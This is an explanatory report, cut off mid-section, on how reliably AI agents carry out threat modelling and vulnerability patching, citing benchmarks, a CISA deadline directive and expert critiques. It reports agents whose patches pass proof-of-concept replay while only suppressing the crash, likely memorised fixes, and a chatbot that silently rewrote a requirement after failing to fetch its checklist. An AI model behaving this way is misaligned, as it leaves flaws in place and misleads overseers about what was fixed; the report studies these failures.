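# Whether AI agents can reliably follow security procedures such as threat modelling and patching

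## What security procedures ask and what it means to follow them reliably

A security procedure is a set sequence of steps for finding how an attacker could harm a piece of software, fixing the flaws that matter, and recording the work. Companies and governments have written such procedures for people for decades. They now hand parts of the work to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that read code, run scanners, draft lists of threats, and write patches. An agent may be very good at finding flaws and still skip a required check, or do it one day and skip it the next. The number of flaws an agent finds therefore doesn't measure how reliably it follows the procedure.

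### Agents and the software around them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools such as a shell (a command line for running programs), a file editor or a network connection. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It sends the model the task and a description of each tool. When the model outputs a request, such as to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or steps. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands all work roughly this way.

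An agent's ability to follow a security procedure depends on its harness as well as its model. If the harness has no password for the live server, the agent can write a patch but cannot install it. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the harness has to cut or summarise earlier text, and a rule from the first page of the procedure may be lost by the time it applies. Most systems also choose each piece of output partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. A claim that a model "can follow the procedure" therefore means little without knowing the harness and the number of runs.

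### One small application, from diagram to record

Suppose a small US federal agency runs a website where schools book tours of its building. A teacher opens an account, picks a date and uploads a list of the pupils coming. Staff manage the bookings on an admin page. The site is written in PHP, a programming language common on web servers, and stores bookings in a database and pupil lists in a folder. The site is invented, but its security flaws are common ones.

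The work starts with a threat model, a structured account of what the site does, what it trusts, what could go wrong and what the agency will do about it. Many practitioners build one by answering four questions popularised by Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? A data flow diagram answers the first question by showing the teacher's browser, the web server, the database and the folder, with arrows for the data that moves between them and a dashed line wherever data crosses from people the agency does not control into systems that it does. Finding out what belongs in the diagram is harder than drawing it. For example, a contractor's nightly backup might also hold the pupil lists, and if nobody includes it in the diagram, the agency will probably overlook it in the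 later steps.

STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, helps answer "what can go wrong". The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and the analyst considers each of them for each part of the diagram. On the tour site, a stranger could guess a staff password and log in as staff (spoofing). A teacher could change the booking number in the address bar to move another school's visit (tampering) or download that school's pupil list (information disclosure). A staff member could delete a booking and later deny it, because the site keeps no log (repudiation). Someone could upload files until the disk is full (denial of service), or upload a PHP script in place of a pupil list and get the server to run it (elevation of privilege). The checklist makes it harder to forget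 a whole category of threat, but it doesn't help the analyst choose which threats are worth a developer's time.

The next step is to run two scanners. One searches the site's own source code for patterns that often signal a flaw. The other compares the installed versions of PHP and its libraries with public lists of known vulnerabilities, each with an identifier from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) database. An agent can start both with a couple of commands, but a scan of the wrong folder also reports no problems.

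Then someone has to triage the results by deciding whether each reported flaw is real, how severe it is and what to fix first. A proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that shows someone can trigger the flaw, establishes that it is real. For the pupil lists, a tester could log in as one teacher, request another teacher's booking number and see whether the list arrives. Severity is harder to judge. The list holds children's names and little else, so one agency might treat the flaw as an emergency while another leaves it until the following week.

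The patch is a few lines that check whether the logged-in teacher owns the booking. The edit and delete pages may lack the same check, so a good patch covers them too. To verify the patch, the agent replays the proof-of-concept attack, tries variations of it, and confirms that teachers can still download their own lists. The agent, or a person if the harness does not let the agent deploy, then takes a backup, installs the patch on a test copy, moves it to the live server and checks it again there. The record includes what the flaw was, who made each decision, which version is now running and the evidence that the fix works.

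Replaying a PoC and filling in the record are close to mechanical. Drawing the diagram, ranking threats and flaws, deciding how much the patch should cover, and deciding when verification is sufficient all require judgement. Deployment also requires some if it means taking the booking page down in the middle of the school term.

All of these steps predate the AI era. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered most of them in its *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022), which sorts good practice into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Threat modelling is part of producing well-secured software. Responding to vulnerabilities includes confirming, ranking and fixing flaws, and looking for their root causes so that the same mistakes do not recur. NIST's *Guide to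 Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) covers the work of organisations that run the software. An organisation learns that a vulnerability affects its systems, decides whether to accept, mitigate, transfer or avoid the risk, carries out that response, verifies it and keeps monitoring.

NIST wrote both documents for organisations staffed by people, and the framework deliberately describes outcomes rather than methods. An experienced engineer fills the gaps by remembering what went wrong last time, while an agent relies on what it learned in training and whatever text the harness supplies.

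### A written patch and a fixed server

Remediation is the whole process of getting from a confirmed flaw to a fix running on the affected systems. People often call this "patching", as though it were a single act, but writing the patch is only one step, and for most organisations somebody else does it.

The tour site would have had this problem in October 2026, when PHP itself turned out to have two critical flaws, jointly nicknamed PHP2Shell. Either could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. The PHP developers released fixes on 21 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, so the site's operator would not have had to write any code. On 26 October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies, listed the flaws as exploited and gave those agencies until 29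 October to respond. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that they had to find every vulnerable copy of PHP, including copies embedded in other products, coordinate with contractors and service providers, and verify that the updates had reached the machines running the code. PHP versions 8.1 and earlier no longer receive support, so some agencies had no fix to install. CISA advised taking those systems offline until their owners could patch or update them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

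An agent can make mistakes here that a test of patch-writing won't catch. It might update the files on disk but leave the old PHP processes running until the next restart. It might fix the web server but miss a second copy of PHP inside a help-desk product. Even a perfect deployment does not remove an intruder who got in the week before, as Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik pointed out to MeriTalk.

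There was reason to hurry. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, according to its chief executive in ITPro. The security company CrowdStrike said on 23 October that it had not observed a successful attempt. CISA's listing three days later indicated evidence of active exploitation, so an agency that held off until there was proof would have waited five days.

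### The three-day deadline

The October deadline comes from Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026. One reason CISA (2026) gave when announcing it was that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. A public patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, and language models can help work backwards from the changed code to an attack. Federal deadlines had averaged between two and three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The limit for the riskiest flaws is now three calendar days.

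The directive's text, as it appears in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, bases an agency's deadline on four yes-or-no conditions: whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit it, and whether exploitation gives total rather than partial control of the software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcome for all sixteen combinations, which reduce to five rows.

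| Conditions that hold | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| None, or total control alone | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |
| Public exposure alone; automation alone; automation and total control | 60 days |
| KEV listing alone; any pair except automation and total control | 14 days |
| Exposure and automation, with either a KEV listing or total control but not both | 3 days |
| KEV listing and total control, with exposure, automation or both | 3 days, plus a forensic check for signs of compromise |

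Any three of the conditions are enough to trigger the three-day limit. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or when the agency identifies it on a system and updates the federal reporting dashboard, whichever comes first. It runs separately for each affected system. The time allowed shrinks if CISA later adds the flaw to the catalogue, and may grow if the agency takes the system off the internet. Remediation means eliminating the vulnerability, whether by patching, decommissioning the system or otherwise. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, says agencies must follow the full timelines from 7 December 2026 and stresses that they are maximums. The PHP deadline could fall earlier, in October, because the directive immediately required agencies to meet the dates CISA sets in its catalogue.

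A short program could look up the deadline in the directive's table, but the answers that go into the lookup can require judgement. Between 21 and 26 October, the PHP flaws were not yet in the catalogue. The tour site faced the internet, and running arbitrary code counts as total control, so the table gave a deadline of three days if attackers could reliably automate the attack and fourteen if they could not. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, which MeriTalk reported, a universal exploit was unlikely because an attacker had to adapt the code to each target's PHP version, application and supporting software, but a reliable exploit for one widely used configuration was possible. A careful analyst could therefore defend either answer. FedRAMP avoids this difficulty for cloud providers by requiring them to assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that attackers can automate an exploit.

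After the listing, the site had a three-day deadline and needed a forensic check, whichever answer was given. Taking it offline would have extended the deadline only if the attack could not be automated. An agent that applied "offline means a later deadline" as a general rule would have got this wrong for an automatable flaw.

CISA publishes ratings for automation and technical impact. According to the directive, these cover every CVE, but Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck puts the coverage at 45.8% in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. That would leave agencies to judge more than half of all CVEs themselves. VulnCheck has an interest in the gap because it sells the missing ratings, but the figure is specific enough for CISA to contest. Such judgements can also become outdated. According to UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two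 critical PHP vulnerabilities*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, the PHP2Shell bugs had been known for two years, and PHP's maintainers had left them alone because they saw no practical way to exploit them. Then researchers at the security firm Calif found a way with the help of an AI model. If that account is right, a triage decision that was reasonable in 2024 had become wrong by 2026, even though the bugs had not changed.

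It is uncertain whether agencies can meet the three-day limit. At one agency that CISA examined, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the limit and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, so the directive also reduces some work. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" about three days across more than a hundred agencies, Federal News Network reported. In Verizon figures that CISA officials quote in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve a catalogued flaw. The gap between 43 days and three is a strong argument for handing the work to agents, but the three-day limit also leaves less time for a person to check what the agents did.

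### Precision, recall and oracles

An agent's triage can be measured by precision, the share of reported items that are real flaws, and recall, the share of real flaws that are reported. Suppose the tour site's own code contains 10 real flaws and the code scanner reports 20 items, of which 8 are real. Precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. An agent then dismisses 10 of the items as false alarms, including one real flaw. Of the 10 items left, 7 are real, so precision rises to 70% and recall falls to 70%. The developers have half as many items to read, but one more real flaw will stay in the site.

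Calculating recall, the share of a program's flaws that an agent finds, requires knowing how many flaws the program has. Nobody knows this for a live system, so any recall figure for one is a guess. In a test, a researcher can plant flaws in a program or use an old version whose flaws have since been discovered, but even then the true total may be higher.

Both measures also need an oracle, the test or judge that decides whether an output counts as correct. Suppose the agent patches the 7 flaws and the oracle is a test that replays each PoC. If none of the PoCs still works, the score is 7 out of 7. But a reviewer who reads the patches finds that two of them block only the exact input in the PoC, so a slightly different input still gets through. With the reviewer as oracle, the same patches score 5 out of 7, or 71%. When two studies report very different success rates, their oracles are among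 the first things to compare.

### What "reliably" means

An agent follows a procedure reliably if it reaches a correct result, takes the steps the procedure requires, and does both consistently across repeated runs. An agent can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, it can fix the download flaw correctly without ever looking at the edit page, or carry out every step and misjudge the severity. Tests of compliance with written procedures have found that agents can also finish a task while breaking the rules that came with it.

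The steps of a security procedure matter partly because the result often cannot be seen. A server on which an agent made the forensic check and found nothing looks the same as one on which the agent skipped it. The difference shows up only if an intruder was there, and by then the response is late. A supervisor therefore has to rely mostly on the steps and a record of them. The agent also has to be consistent across repeated runs, because new flaws arrive every week and a federal agency has to get the answer right on each affected system. The agent's wording may vary from run to run, but its decisions should stay the same, at least where the facts are the same.

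An agent that rarely fails at any single step can still often fail at the whole procedure. The tour site went through seven steps, counting the diagram and STRIDE together as the threat model: model, scan, triage, patch, verify, deploy and record. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all seven right is 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, so about three runs in ten contain at least one error. The chance that five such runs all succeed is 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.17. To get the whole procedure right 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.3% of the time.

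The multiplication assumes that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, and that each run is independent of the others. Real errors probably violate both assumptions. If the backup is missing from the diagram, the scan, the triage and the verification may all go wrong in the same run. Errors that cluster like this spoil fewer runs. With each step still right 95% of the time overall, the success rate for the whole procedure could be as high as 95%, if all the errors fell in the same runs, or as low as 65%, if no two ever did. A good verification step may also catch a bad patch and send it back, in which case an early error need not spoil the run.

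The independence assumption matters even more for repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds on seven applications out of ten and always fails on the other three, because of some fixed blind spot, also averages 70%. For an application picked at random, the chance that five runs all succeed is 70%, compared with 17% if the runs were independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is also 70%, compared with more than 99% for independent runs. Benchmark papers call these two quantities pass^k (all k runs succeed) and pass@k (at least one does). Both agents have the same average over single runs, even though these quantities differ.

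Random errors and blind spots also need different remedies. If the errors are random, an agency can run the agent several times and investigate every disagreement. This doesn't work for a blind spot, because an agent that always overlooks the backup will leave it out of all five runs, and no disagreement will reveal the omission.

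## Threat modelling tested against experts and known vulnerabilities

Nobody can show that a threat model is complete, because someone can always think of another threat. Researchers therefore need an external reference to score one. Some compare the agent's threats with a list that people wrote for the same system. Others give the agent a diagram of an application deliberately built with flaws, and count how many of those flaws the agent's threats cover.

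In the tour site example, a security engineer lists 12 threats and an agent lists 20, of which 8 match the engineer's. The agent's recall is 67% and its precision is 40%. But some of the agent's 12 unmatched threats may be real ones that the engineer forgot. If the engineer left out the nightly backup, including it would lower the agent's precision even though the threat is real. Experts also disagree with each other and write at different levels of detail, so one engineer may list "outsiders read pupil data" as a single threat while another splits it into five.

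A deliberately vulnerable application comes with a list of its flaws, so the score doesn't depend on what an expert happened to think of. The list is less useful for identifying false alarms, because a threat that matches no flaw on it may be foolish, or may be a sensible one that this application happens to guard against. People also build these applications mostly to teach common flaws, so an agent that listed the same threats for every system would probably do well. And someone still has to decide whether a vague threat such as "an attacker manipulates requests" anticipates a particular flaw.

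### One threat on a 5G network

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, tested a much smaller task than full threat modelling. They gave five models the name of a known threat to a 5G phone network and asked which of the six STRIDE categories applied. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar, all from 2024 or early 2025. The correct answers came from 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, and from earlier published research, including their group's own.

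One of the threats concerns N1, the link between a phone and the AMF, the part of the network that registers the phone. An attacker impersonates the AMF. GPT-4o, working without examples or web search, answered spoofing and elevation of privilege. The reference answer is information disclosure alone, because the phone sends its identifiers to the impostor.

Most people would call impersonation spoofing, though, and all five models did so under every prompt. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy attribute the mismatch to perspective. They classified the threat from the phone user's perspective, while the models probably used the AMF's. The prompt didn't specify a perspective, and the researchers acknowledge that their classification may not be the only valid one, so it would be harsh to call this a security mistake.

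The models did worse, and their errors matter more, on eavesdropping on F1, a link inside a 5G base station. Nearly every answer listed only information disclosure. The reference answer adds spoofing and tampering, because an attacker who can read unprotected traffic may also be able to replay or alter it. The models also tended to leave out repudiation when an attacker sits between two parts of the network and changes the data, even though the sender could then deny having sent the altered version. On the tour site, a model that stopped at the first consequence in the same way would warn that strangers can read a pupil list, but not that they could use it to pose as the school.

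The test required 36 yes-or-no decisions, one for each pairing of six threats with six categories. Average accuracy was 63% with a bare prompt and 71% when the models had worked examples and web search, and the best model reached 72%. Only 14 of the 36 correct answers are yes, so a program that always answered no would score 61%. Some of the improvement came from a worked example that nearly matched a test item. Both were attacks that force the network to use weaker security, on different links but with the same correct answer. With the examples but no web search, all five models got the test item entirely right.

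Accuracy here overstates the performance of a model that ticks few categories, so the researchers also report F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The average F1 with a bare prompt was 52%, lower than the 56% that ticking all six categories for every threat would score.

In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), the same group tested eight small open models on the six threats. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 with between one and eight billion parameters, and some had received extra training on telecoms or security text. The underlying Llama models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The researchers varied the prompt, its formatting and the method of selecting output words, which gave 52 configurations. They scored each configuration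 by multiplying its F1 by the share of its outputs that were usable.

The best configuration, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with worked examples, scored 68.75%. Only 8 of the 52 configurations beat the 56% that comes from selecting every option, and all 8 were eight-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt. The task was also easier than in 2025, because each threat now came with a description that often contained the answer. For example, the description of eavesdropping stated that it could lead to spoofing and tampering.

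Some outputs were unusable because models invented categories outside STRIDE, returned nothing, wrote code, or explained why a threat was spoofing and then labelled it tampering. In the worst configuration, 70% of outputs were unusable. No model answered that it couldn't decide. Extra security training did not reliably help. Foundation-Sec, Cisco's security-trained version of Llama 3.1, beat the ordinary Llama 3.1 in four of the eight settings where both were tested and lost in the other four.

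Pourhanifeh and colleagues also repeated each question ten times with some randomness and kept a category if it appeared in at least half the answers. The smaller models often gave different answers between runs. The larger ones were more consistent, but the vote did not reliably make them more accurate. In a single run without randomness, the best configuration got 10 of the 36 decisions wrong, 7 of them by including a category that did not apply. After ten runs and a vote, it got 12 wrong, 9 of them for the same reason.

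### Whole systems and human lists

Classifying threats that somebody else has found is only part of threat modelling. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 designs for applications that run on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each design comes with the code that sets up its servers, storage and permissions, and with a threat model that two security engineers wrote together. The project took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. The paper describes the designs as real-world, although engineers produced them with the help of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reviewed them and deployed the code to a test environment. The comparison excludes that model to avoid favouring it.

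Six models from 2024 and 2025 read the code and wrote their own threat models, three times per setting. GPT-4.1, given three worked examples and a description of how the components connect, got the best score in every row below. The last column shows GPT-4o's scores when it had only the code.

| What had to match the engineers' threat model | Labels to choose from | GPT-4.1, best setting | GPT-4o, code only |
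|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE category | 6 | 98.7% | 60.9% |
| OWASP Top 10 category (common web risks) | 10 | 90.0% | 42.0% |
| AWS service affected | 146 in the dataset | 56.0% | 20.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK technique (known attacker methods) | hundreds | 49.9% | 17.4% |
| CWE entry (types of software weakness) | hundreds | 39.1% | 17.9% |

The framework scores measure recall, so they don't penalize a model for listing extra threats. Any long list of threats uses all six STRIDE categories, so it would probably do very well on the first row even if most of its threats were wrong. The scores fall as the labels get more specific. The row on AWS services is perhaps the most useful for a development team, because someone given a threat tied to the wrong service will check the wrong component. GPT-4.1 named only a little over half the services in the engineers' threat models. The CWE row may be too strict,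 since two competent engineers could file the same flaw under different entries.

A prompt change that helped one model could sharply lower another's score. Describing the connections between components raised GPT-4.1's score on AWS services from 44.7% to 51.3% when the prompt included no examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored 57.6% on STRIDE with that description, but 19.6% once the researchers added three examples. A team that switches models to save money would therefore have to retest its prompts.

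These results look far better than those in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025), which compared threats instead of labels. The researchers built four reference lists of threats, representing novices as well as experts, for two applications that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Six tools, running on models available by 2025, generated 56 threat models. Their threats somewhat resembled those of the human analysts, but the tools performed poorly overall and were weakest on expert-level threats. The choice of prompting method made about as much difference as the choice of model.

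A tool that mostly finds what novices find can help a team of novices work faster, but it doesn't replace the specialist they lack. However, software did the matching by comparing the meaning of sentences, so it could have scored two descriptions of the same attack as different because they seemed to share few ideas.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* covers more systems. It uses descriptions of 24 systems with 745 known threats between them, about 31 per system, to test OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, and a version of Anthropic's Sonnet. The tests used either a single agent or two agents working together. The paper reports that the outputs lacked the depth and reliability of expert work, but that the models also found plausible threats missing from the reference list, which strict scoring would have counted as false alarms.

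### Flaws planted on purpose

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the limits of expert lists by using applications with known flaws. They compared ThreMoLIA, their own tool running on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, a conventional program that derives STRIDE threats from a diagram by fixed rules. They tested both tools on AzureGoat, which runs on Microsoft's cloud and has 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a mock bank with 63. They renamed the applications in case GPT-5 had seen them in training. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that would let an attacker exploit it.

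On AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 4. One of the 3 it missed was an insecure direct object reference, the same kind of flaw as the tour site's booking-number bug.

On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 flaws (73%) from the data flow diagram alone, and Microsoft's tool covered 35 (56%). ThreMoLIA covered 54 when it also received extra project documentation, and 52 when it received even more. The merged lists from those two settings covered 58 (92%). The researchers compare this 92% with the 56% for Microsoft's tool, but the merged figure benefits from more documents and more runs. Comparing 73% with 56% is fairer, although the 73% still draws on three runs of ThreMoLIA and the 56% on one run of Microsoft's tool.

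The best ThreMoLIA settings covered all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool covered none. Those ten don't explain the whole gap, because the merged ThreMoLIA list also covers more of the other 53 flaws, with 48 (91%) against 35 (66%) for Microsoft's tool.

The merged figure also shows that the two lists included different flaws. If merging pooled the lists, 4 of the 58 flaws appeared only in the one made with more documentation, and 6 only in the other. An agency that ran the tool once would have missed several flaws that the same model could find.

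Pooling lists helps here because the scoring does not penalise false alarms. Adamov and colleagues argue that threat modelling has no upper limit on valid threats, so they accept any threat that fits the framework, even if the application has no such flaw, and rely on another pass by a language model to delete invented ones. This view of threats is defensible, but it means a list of 500 would score at least as well as a list of 50. They acknowledge that a tool with high coverage may still produce irrelevant threats, and they suggest measuring precision and analysts' time next. ThreMoLIA also draws on catalogues such as the OWASP Top 10, which list the kinds of flaws usually found in vulnerable applications, so a more unusual system with fewer textbook mistakes might be a harder test.

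### Newer models and agents that read code

GPT-5, the newest model behind any of these scores, was more than a year old by October 2026. Newer tools include OpenAI's Codex Security, which drafts an editable threat model from a project's code. For a 2026 conference talk, Francisco, Arima and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT, Gemini and the agent Manus on a real backend system. But there seems to be no published controlled test in which an agent explores an unfamiliar codebase and builds the threat model itself, and the result is scored against experts or known flaws.

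None of the experiments above tested whether an agent would ask what else the system includes. This gap is important because researchers had already done much of the hard work by supplying the name of the threat, the description, the diagram or the complete set of infrastructure code. On the tour site, an agent that didn't ask could leave the contractor's backup out of the diagram. An agent that reads the code might do better than the scores suggest, because it can see details that a diagram leaves out, or worse, because a backup run by a contractor may not appear in the code.

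### Whether a long list helps a team

If an agent lists forty plausible threats, someone has to decide which are real. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned an experiment on whether a model's advice helps people do this, and first ran a pilot with 41 master's students, about half of whom were new to secure design. Each student judged ten real and ten bogus threats, split between two common tasks, updating code on GitHub and deploying software on the Kubernetes platform. Some students could consult GPT-3.5 Turbo, some received a data flow diagram, some had both and some had neither. The table gives each group's averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

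| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Share of accepted threats that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

Students with only the model missed the fewest real threats, but they also accepted more false ones than students without help. Those with both the model and the diagram did little better than chance. Every student who had the model took its first answer. Even so, 14 of the 21 agreed that it was useful on the Kubernetes threats.

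There were only about ten students in each group, so the differences could be partly luck. The reference answers are also debatable. In one threat labelled bogus, an attacker without an account submits code to a GitHub repository. The researchers call it bogus because owners can turn on rules that protect a branch from unwanted changes, but that is true only if the owners have done so. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a very old model. A related pilot from the same period, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), found that ChatGPT rated bogus threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. Newer models may well make that mistake less often, but it is less likely that students have stopped accepting the first answer.

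Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with working practitioners, but they do not appear to have published a completed version. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues report a related experiment with 98 participants, but it examined the diagrams rather than a model's advice. Whether a model helps professionals judge threats therefore remains largely a matter of opinion.

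Adam Shostack, whose four questions the tour site's analyst began with, doubts it. In Shostack + Friends' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he argues that language models write confidently and at tedious length, so readers take the confidence as a sign of knowledge, get bored, and stop checking. Judging the output takes some skill in threat modelling, which is often what a team hoped the model would supply. The students' behaviour fits this argument, but the pilot was small, so it is only weak evidence.

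Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* discusses an example from 2026 in which somebody asked a model to audit a small web application and provide a threat model. Shostack attributes the answer to Claude, although the magazine article he took it from was about GPT-5.4. He doesn't dispute the specific flaws the model listed in the code, such as passwords stored in plain text and a database query open to injection, but he objects to the threat model. Its list of assets mixed things worth protecting, such as the user database, with methods of attack and their consequences. Without a consistent structure, a reader can't easily tell what is missing. A model can therefore find flaws and still do the procedure badly. However, the prompt didn't specify a method, and a harness that worked through the four questions in order might have avoided this problem.

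In Shostack + Friends' *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, Shostack also asked a chatbot to apply a secure-development checklist, published at a web address, to a one-sentence requirement: a user wants to add, view and remove items in a list. The chatbot reported that it couldn't retrieve the checklist but rewrote the requirement anyway, where a careful engineer would have stopped and asked for the checklist. It changed "a user" to "a privileged user" and added the word "securely". The first change took the feature away from ordinary users, which nobody had decided to do, and a developer can't tell from "securely" what to build.

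His deeper objection is that much of the value of threat modelling comes from taking part in it. When developers argue over where a trust boundary should go, they may change the design, and the written record captures little of this. He recalls that when he joined Microsoft, its process had 17 steps, and the first produced a list of assumptions that nobody used. An agent that writes documents quickly could bring back long processes whose output goes unused.

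However, a person starting from scratch may also produce a poor threat model, or none. Shostack himself accepts that using a language model might improve security compared with doing no threat modelling or leaving it to untrained people. A good language model can also describe threats more specifically than a conventional tool. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues contrast a rule-based tool's "User can be spoofed" with a language model's description of an attacker holding up a photograph of the user to fool the face recognition. They consider a description useful if it points to the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system.

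The examples include failures of each kind. ChatGPT gave standard advice about limiting login attempts for a face-recognition system. STRIDE-GPT, an open-source threat-modelling tool, listed the countermeasure "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat. A specialist can delete entries like these in seconds, but a developer who has never done a threat model might add them to a to-do list.

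The case for using a model's list as a first draft is strongest where such a specialist will read it. The security company Okta had recently started using Claude in its threat modelling when it described its process. Colleagues and security experts there review the finished threat model, as they would code. Izar Tarandach, a threat-modelling practitioner whom Shostack quotes, wants the model to ask developers awkward questions as they work, and warns against letting it file threats automatically. His approach keeps developers involved in the analysis, which answers part of Shostack's objection.

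Neither arrangement deals with a threat that is missing from the draft. A reviewer can strike out a bogus threat that is listed, but finding an omission means redoing some of the analysis. A reviewer who starts with forty entries may be less inclined to do that, though none of these experiments measured this effect. An easy precaution would be for the team to draw the diagram and write its own short list before opening the model's. Both lists could still leave out the nightly backup, but the model's draft would not be the reason the team missed it.

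## Patching tested beyond the original crash

A patch is easier to check than a threat model because anyone can run the patched program. But a run only shows how the program handles the inputs tested. The most common test of AI-written patches uses one input, the proof of concept (PoC) that triggered the original crash, and the best agents now pass it more than 97% of the time. When researchers try more inputs, the same agents solve a little under 60% of the tasks.

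### From a clean build to the developers' own tests

The tour site's download flaw shows how much the choice of check matters. Suppose the PoC requests the pupil list for booking 518, which belongs to another school.

The weakest check is whether the patched code builds or, in PHP, loads without an error, because a patch that changes nothing would pass. Replaying the proof-of-concept exploit is better, but a patch that blocks only booking 518, the one the exploit targets, would also pass. Running the site's existing tests would catch a patch that broke the download page, but only if one of them covers that page. Trying related attacks, such as the same exploit on booking 519, would expose the patch that blocks only 518.

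Comparing how the site and a correctly patched copy answer ordinary requests catches a different mistake, such as locking out the staff who manage the bookings. Finally, developers who fix a flaw often add tests for how the repaired code should behave. On this site, one of these tests might catch a patch that passes every other check but stops a teacher who takes over a colleague's booking from getting the list.

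This ranking is rough, because checks on attacks and checks on ordinary use can't replace each other. A patch that turns off all downloads blocks every attack, but it also stops a teacher from downloading her own list. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass PoC replay, old tests and fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs) without fixing the cause, so the flaw stays reachable by another route. The same paper says expert review is usually reliable but too slow for today's backlogs.

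*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (Shehada, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a small expert review of 31 Linux kernel patches by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, all of which stopped the crash. Ten seemed to do the same as the developers' fix. Seven changed the right functions but didn't properly address the cause, and 14 did little except prevent the crash.

### A test that agents had nearly finished

SEC-bench is a set of 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs. For each flaw, the agent must write a patch, given the code, a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers the flaw, and a report from a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. The patch passes if the PoC no longer sets off the sanitizer. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, and it passed 97.3% of the tasks.

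The fixes for these flaws are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Shen and colleagues estimated how often agents reproduced them by scoring each patch's similarity to the developers' fix from 0 to 1, ignoring comments and the wording of error messages. They treated patches scoring above 0.75 as memorised. Codex produced such patches on 22.0% of tasks, OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 24.3% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 27.7%, an average of about 25%. The same three models averaged 11% when they saw only the vulnerable code and had no tools.

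Similarity doesn't prove memorisation, because many fixes are short length checks that most programmers would write the same way, and an agent that can run its patch will probably find the right place more often than a model that can't. Still, a quarter is large enough to be a concern in a test meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar code.

The 97.3% is also in doubt because of where agents put their patches. A crash report includes the crash stack, which lists the functions the program was running when it failed. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed something outside that list. In 64% of these cases, agents changed a function on the list, and the PoC no longer caused a crash.

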